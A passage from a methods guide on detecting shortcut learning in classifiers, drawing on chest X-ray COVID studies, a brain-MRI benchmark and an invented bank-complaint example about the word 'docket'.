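Giving both models the same training settings can put one of them at a disadvantage. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI*, Asare (2026) trained a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny, that classified 95.9% of test images correctly, half a point more than another model, MedSigLIP. With MedSigLIP's batch size and image scaling, the network's accuracy fell to 94.2%, 1.2 points below MedSigLIP's. It is fairer to give each model the same amount of tuning, for example by trying 30 settings for each and choosing the best on validation data.

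Researchers can judge whether a remaining gap between two models is real by counting the inputs that only one of them gets right. In Asare's study, the best and worst of the six main networks differed in accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on 1,600 images. Of these two, only the best was right on 26 images, and only the worst on 9. That difference would be statistically significant in a single comparison, but it was not after Asare corrected for making 15 comparisons.

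If one model still performs better after tuning, the researcher can also weaken it by giving it less training data, then check whether the finding still holds. Stopping its training early is riskier, because networks tend to learn shortcuts first.

Matching the two models' accuracy does not rule out a shared shortcut if the test data contain the shortcut too. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two small networks to recognise four shapes, each usually paired with its own texture. The convolutional network correctly classified 89.4% of images that kept this pairing, and the transformer classified all of them correctly. When shape and texture conflicted, their accuracies were 5.6% and 3.8%.

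### Chest X-rays from another hospital

In 2020 several groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals.

Their first dataset imitated those groups' datasets. It combined 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital, all negative, with 408 from an online collection of journal figures and web images. Every positive case came from the online collection, so any feature peculiar to that collection also indicated the disease. The second dataset came from one region of Spain and combined 96,270 negative X-rays from a single hospital with 1,596 positive ones from several. DeGrave and colleagues trained a convolutional network on each dataset, repeating this with five random splits, and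 tested it on both. Their scores use the same measure as in the civil war study, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Training data | New images from the same dataset | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and online collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5, and the second lost about 60%. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to be safer because the positive and negative images came from the same region.

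Testing a second family of classifier would not have revealed the problem. DeGrave and colleagues also trained an older, simpler convolutional network and a logistic regression. These scored between 0.75 and 0.93 on images from the dataset they were trained on, and between 0.49 and 0.70 on images from the other. The logistic regression was not entirely independent, since it used features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. The simpler models failed in the same way as the original, though they may not have used the same cues.

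Another possible explanation was that "positive" meant different things in the two datasets. Authors tend to publish X-rays with visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. When the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted possible signs of COVID-19, the outside score rose only from 0.70 to 0.74.

DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps to look for the cues. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, as well as arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. To test the letters' effect on the prediction, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised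 it more. The positive image's probability fell only from above 99.9% to 98.8%, so the network's prediction did not depend on the letters alone. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the predicted probability.

Even the outside scores may be too high. The difference in shoulder position existed in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex in both, so a network could use either as a shortcut and still do fairly well on the outside data. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the outside score came from these shared cues.

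The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, reported that at least one of the faulty models had reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research. The underlying problem persists in newer architectures. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies a component that responds to the text in the corners of chest X-rays across two datasets and three architectures.

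### The same tests in 2026

Asare compared convolutional networks, transformers and large pretrained models on brain scans that showed one of three kinds of tumour or no tumour. The six main networks were 94.5% to 95.6% accurate on the original collection, and any two gave the same label to at least 95% of the images. All six were wrong on 52 of the 1,600 images. If their errors had been independent, all six would almost never have been wrong on the same image.

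According to its description, the outside dataset came from a hospital in Bangladesh. Asare found that 71.8% of its 5,941 images were near-duplicates of images in the original collection, so researchers need to check for duplicates before calling a dataset independent. On the 1,675 images that remained, accuracy ranged from 95.0% for one of the transformers to 77.6% for MedSigLIP, which had scored highest on the validation data.

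Asare also blanked out parts of the scans. Removing the background lowered the six networks' accuracy by at most 1.3 points, while removing the brain lowered it to between 25.8% and 39.9%, where guessing would score 25%. Yet logistic regressions trained only on the backgrounds, using features from pretrained networks, were 84% to 89% accurate, so the backgrounds contained strong clues that the six networks apparently used little.

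These tests don't rule out every shortcut. Blanking the brain leaves its outline, which may have helped the logistic regressions. Blanking the background leaves differences in contrast or sharpness inside the brain, and 391 of the 400 test images without a tumour came from a single source. Asare also trained each network with only one seed, so MedSigLIP's poor result could reflect its design, its pretraining or that run.

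In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to real chest X-rays. All four existing models they tested also changed their predictions for diseases that had not been added. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. But radiologists who checked the edited images saw an unrequested enlarged heart in 92% of those with added lung fluid and in 35% to 50% of those with other added conditions, so a higher prediction for an enlarged heart was sometimes correct. Before treating a changed prediction as evidence of a shortcut, someone has to confirm that the edit left the other labels true.

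### An invented example: the word "docket"

A bank wants to label customer complaints as urgent or routine. It has 10,000 labelled complaints, half from its North office and half from its South office. About 90% of the North complaints are urgent, compared with 10% of the South complaints. Staff type up the complaints from phone calls. North staff always write "docket" where South staff write "case", but the researcher doesn't know this.

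The researcher fine-tunes a language model and finds that "docket" raises its predictions of "urgent" more than any other word. This seems reasonable, because customers with an open docket have complained before. The researcher then tests whether the word predicts urgency at any of the bank's offices. The finding could instead be due to a quirk of the language model, an artefact of the attribution method or a shortcut.

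For the second model, the researcher picks a logistic regression that uses only word counts. It has no pretraining, and its weights can be read directly, so the researcher can use it to test the first two rival explanations. For the finding to pass, "docket" must rank among the top ten of 5,000 words in at least four of five runs of each model. As a null control, the researcher shuffles the labels and retrains each model 19 times.

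| Test | Language model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 2,000 new complaints from North and South | 93% | 92% |
| Runs with "docket" in the top ten | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The same with shuffled labels | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Accuracy after retraining without "docket" | 84% | 80% |
| Routine South complaints labelled urgent, before and after changing "case" to "docket" | 2% → 52% | 2% → 62% |
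| Accuracy on 1,000 complaints from the East office | 73% | 68% |
| The same after retraining without "docket" | 83% | 79% |

The researcher removed the word by replacing it with "case" in every complaint. Deleting it would not have been enough, because "case" would still have identified complaints from the South office.

The first four rows support the finding. The fifth is a warning, because "case" and "docket" mean the same thing, so swapping them can't make a routine complaint urgent. The outside data confirm the problem. Staff in the East write "case", and half of their complaints are urgent. Retraining without "docket" lowers the language model's score by 9 points on the original offices but raises it by 10 points in the East.

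The drop in the East follows from how the models use the word. The language model labels 98% of complaints correctly when the word points to the correct label and 48% when it doesn't. In the original data the word points to the correct label 90% of the time, which gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 48% = 93%. In the East every complaint looks like one from the South, so the model gets 98% of the routine complaints right but only 48% of the urgent ones, an average of 73%.

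If the bank's file records the office, the researcher could have found the problem without new data. Within the North office, every complaint contains "docket", and the model's balanced accuracy is also 73%.

One experiment by Park and colleagues on image networks suggests that broad pretraining may not protect the language model. They first trained networks on photographs overlaid with textures unrelated to the labels. These networks were right on 30.5% of images whose texture pointed to the wrong class. After one pass through data in which the texture revealed the label, their accuracy on such images fell to 4.7%, and after 48 passes it fell to zero.

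### Cost and common mistakes

The example requires 29 training runs of the language model: five for the baseline, five without the word and 19 for the null control. At an hour each, the runs take a little over a day. DeGrave and colleagues' networks took about five hours per run, so the same plan would have taken six days on one graphics card. Training is random enough that the team eventually audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

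Edits and outside tests don't require retraining, so a researcher who already has outside data can save money by running them early, as long as nobody uses the results to tune the models. Labelling outside data may cost more than the computing. At two minutes per complaint, 1,000 complaints take about 33 hours.

A common mistake is to choose the second model after seeing the results of several. In the earlier worked example, a second model had a 20% chance of reproducing an artefact. If a researcher tries five such models and their mistakes are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one reproduces it. Picking a model this way is a form of the x-hacking mentioned earlier, and *X Hacking* (2024) notes that the search can also cover data transformations and ways of filling in missing values. Naming the second model in advance prevents this, and reporting every model tried at least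 lets readers see it.

Reporting only the pairs that agree has a similar effect. If six models form two groups of three, with agreement inside each group and none between them, six pairs agree and nine don't. Reporting only the six would make either group's finding appear widely supported.

Researchers also sometimes treat a mismatch with a much weaker model as evidence against the finding. If the bank's logistic regression had barely beaten guessing, the absence of "docket" from its top ten would have been very weak evidence against it.

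### Reading the result

A fall in overall accuracy on outside data doesn't show which feature caused it. In the table below, a finding survives if the feature still helps predict the label in the outside data, and fails if the feature misleads the models or no longer helps. "Docket" fails because no complaint from the East contains it and the models do better on those complaints without it.

| Families | Outside data | What the researcher may conclude | What to do next |
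|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Survives | The feature predicts the label in both places, and the finding doesn't depend on one family. It could still be a shortcut that both places share. | Edit the feature, and look for a third source that differs in any cue still under suspicion. |
| Agree | Fails | The feature is probably a shared shortcut, unless the two sources define the labels differently. | Compare the labels, find out what the feature marks, then retrain without it and test again. |
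| Disagree | Survives | The feature carries real information, but one model can't use it or uses a substitute. | Check accuracy, near copies and interactions before blaming either model. |
| Disagree | Fails | The finding is probably an artefact, or a shortcut that only one model learned. | Repeat the null control and the seeds. Drop the general claim, but report the feature if a model in use relies on it. |
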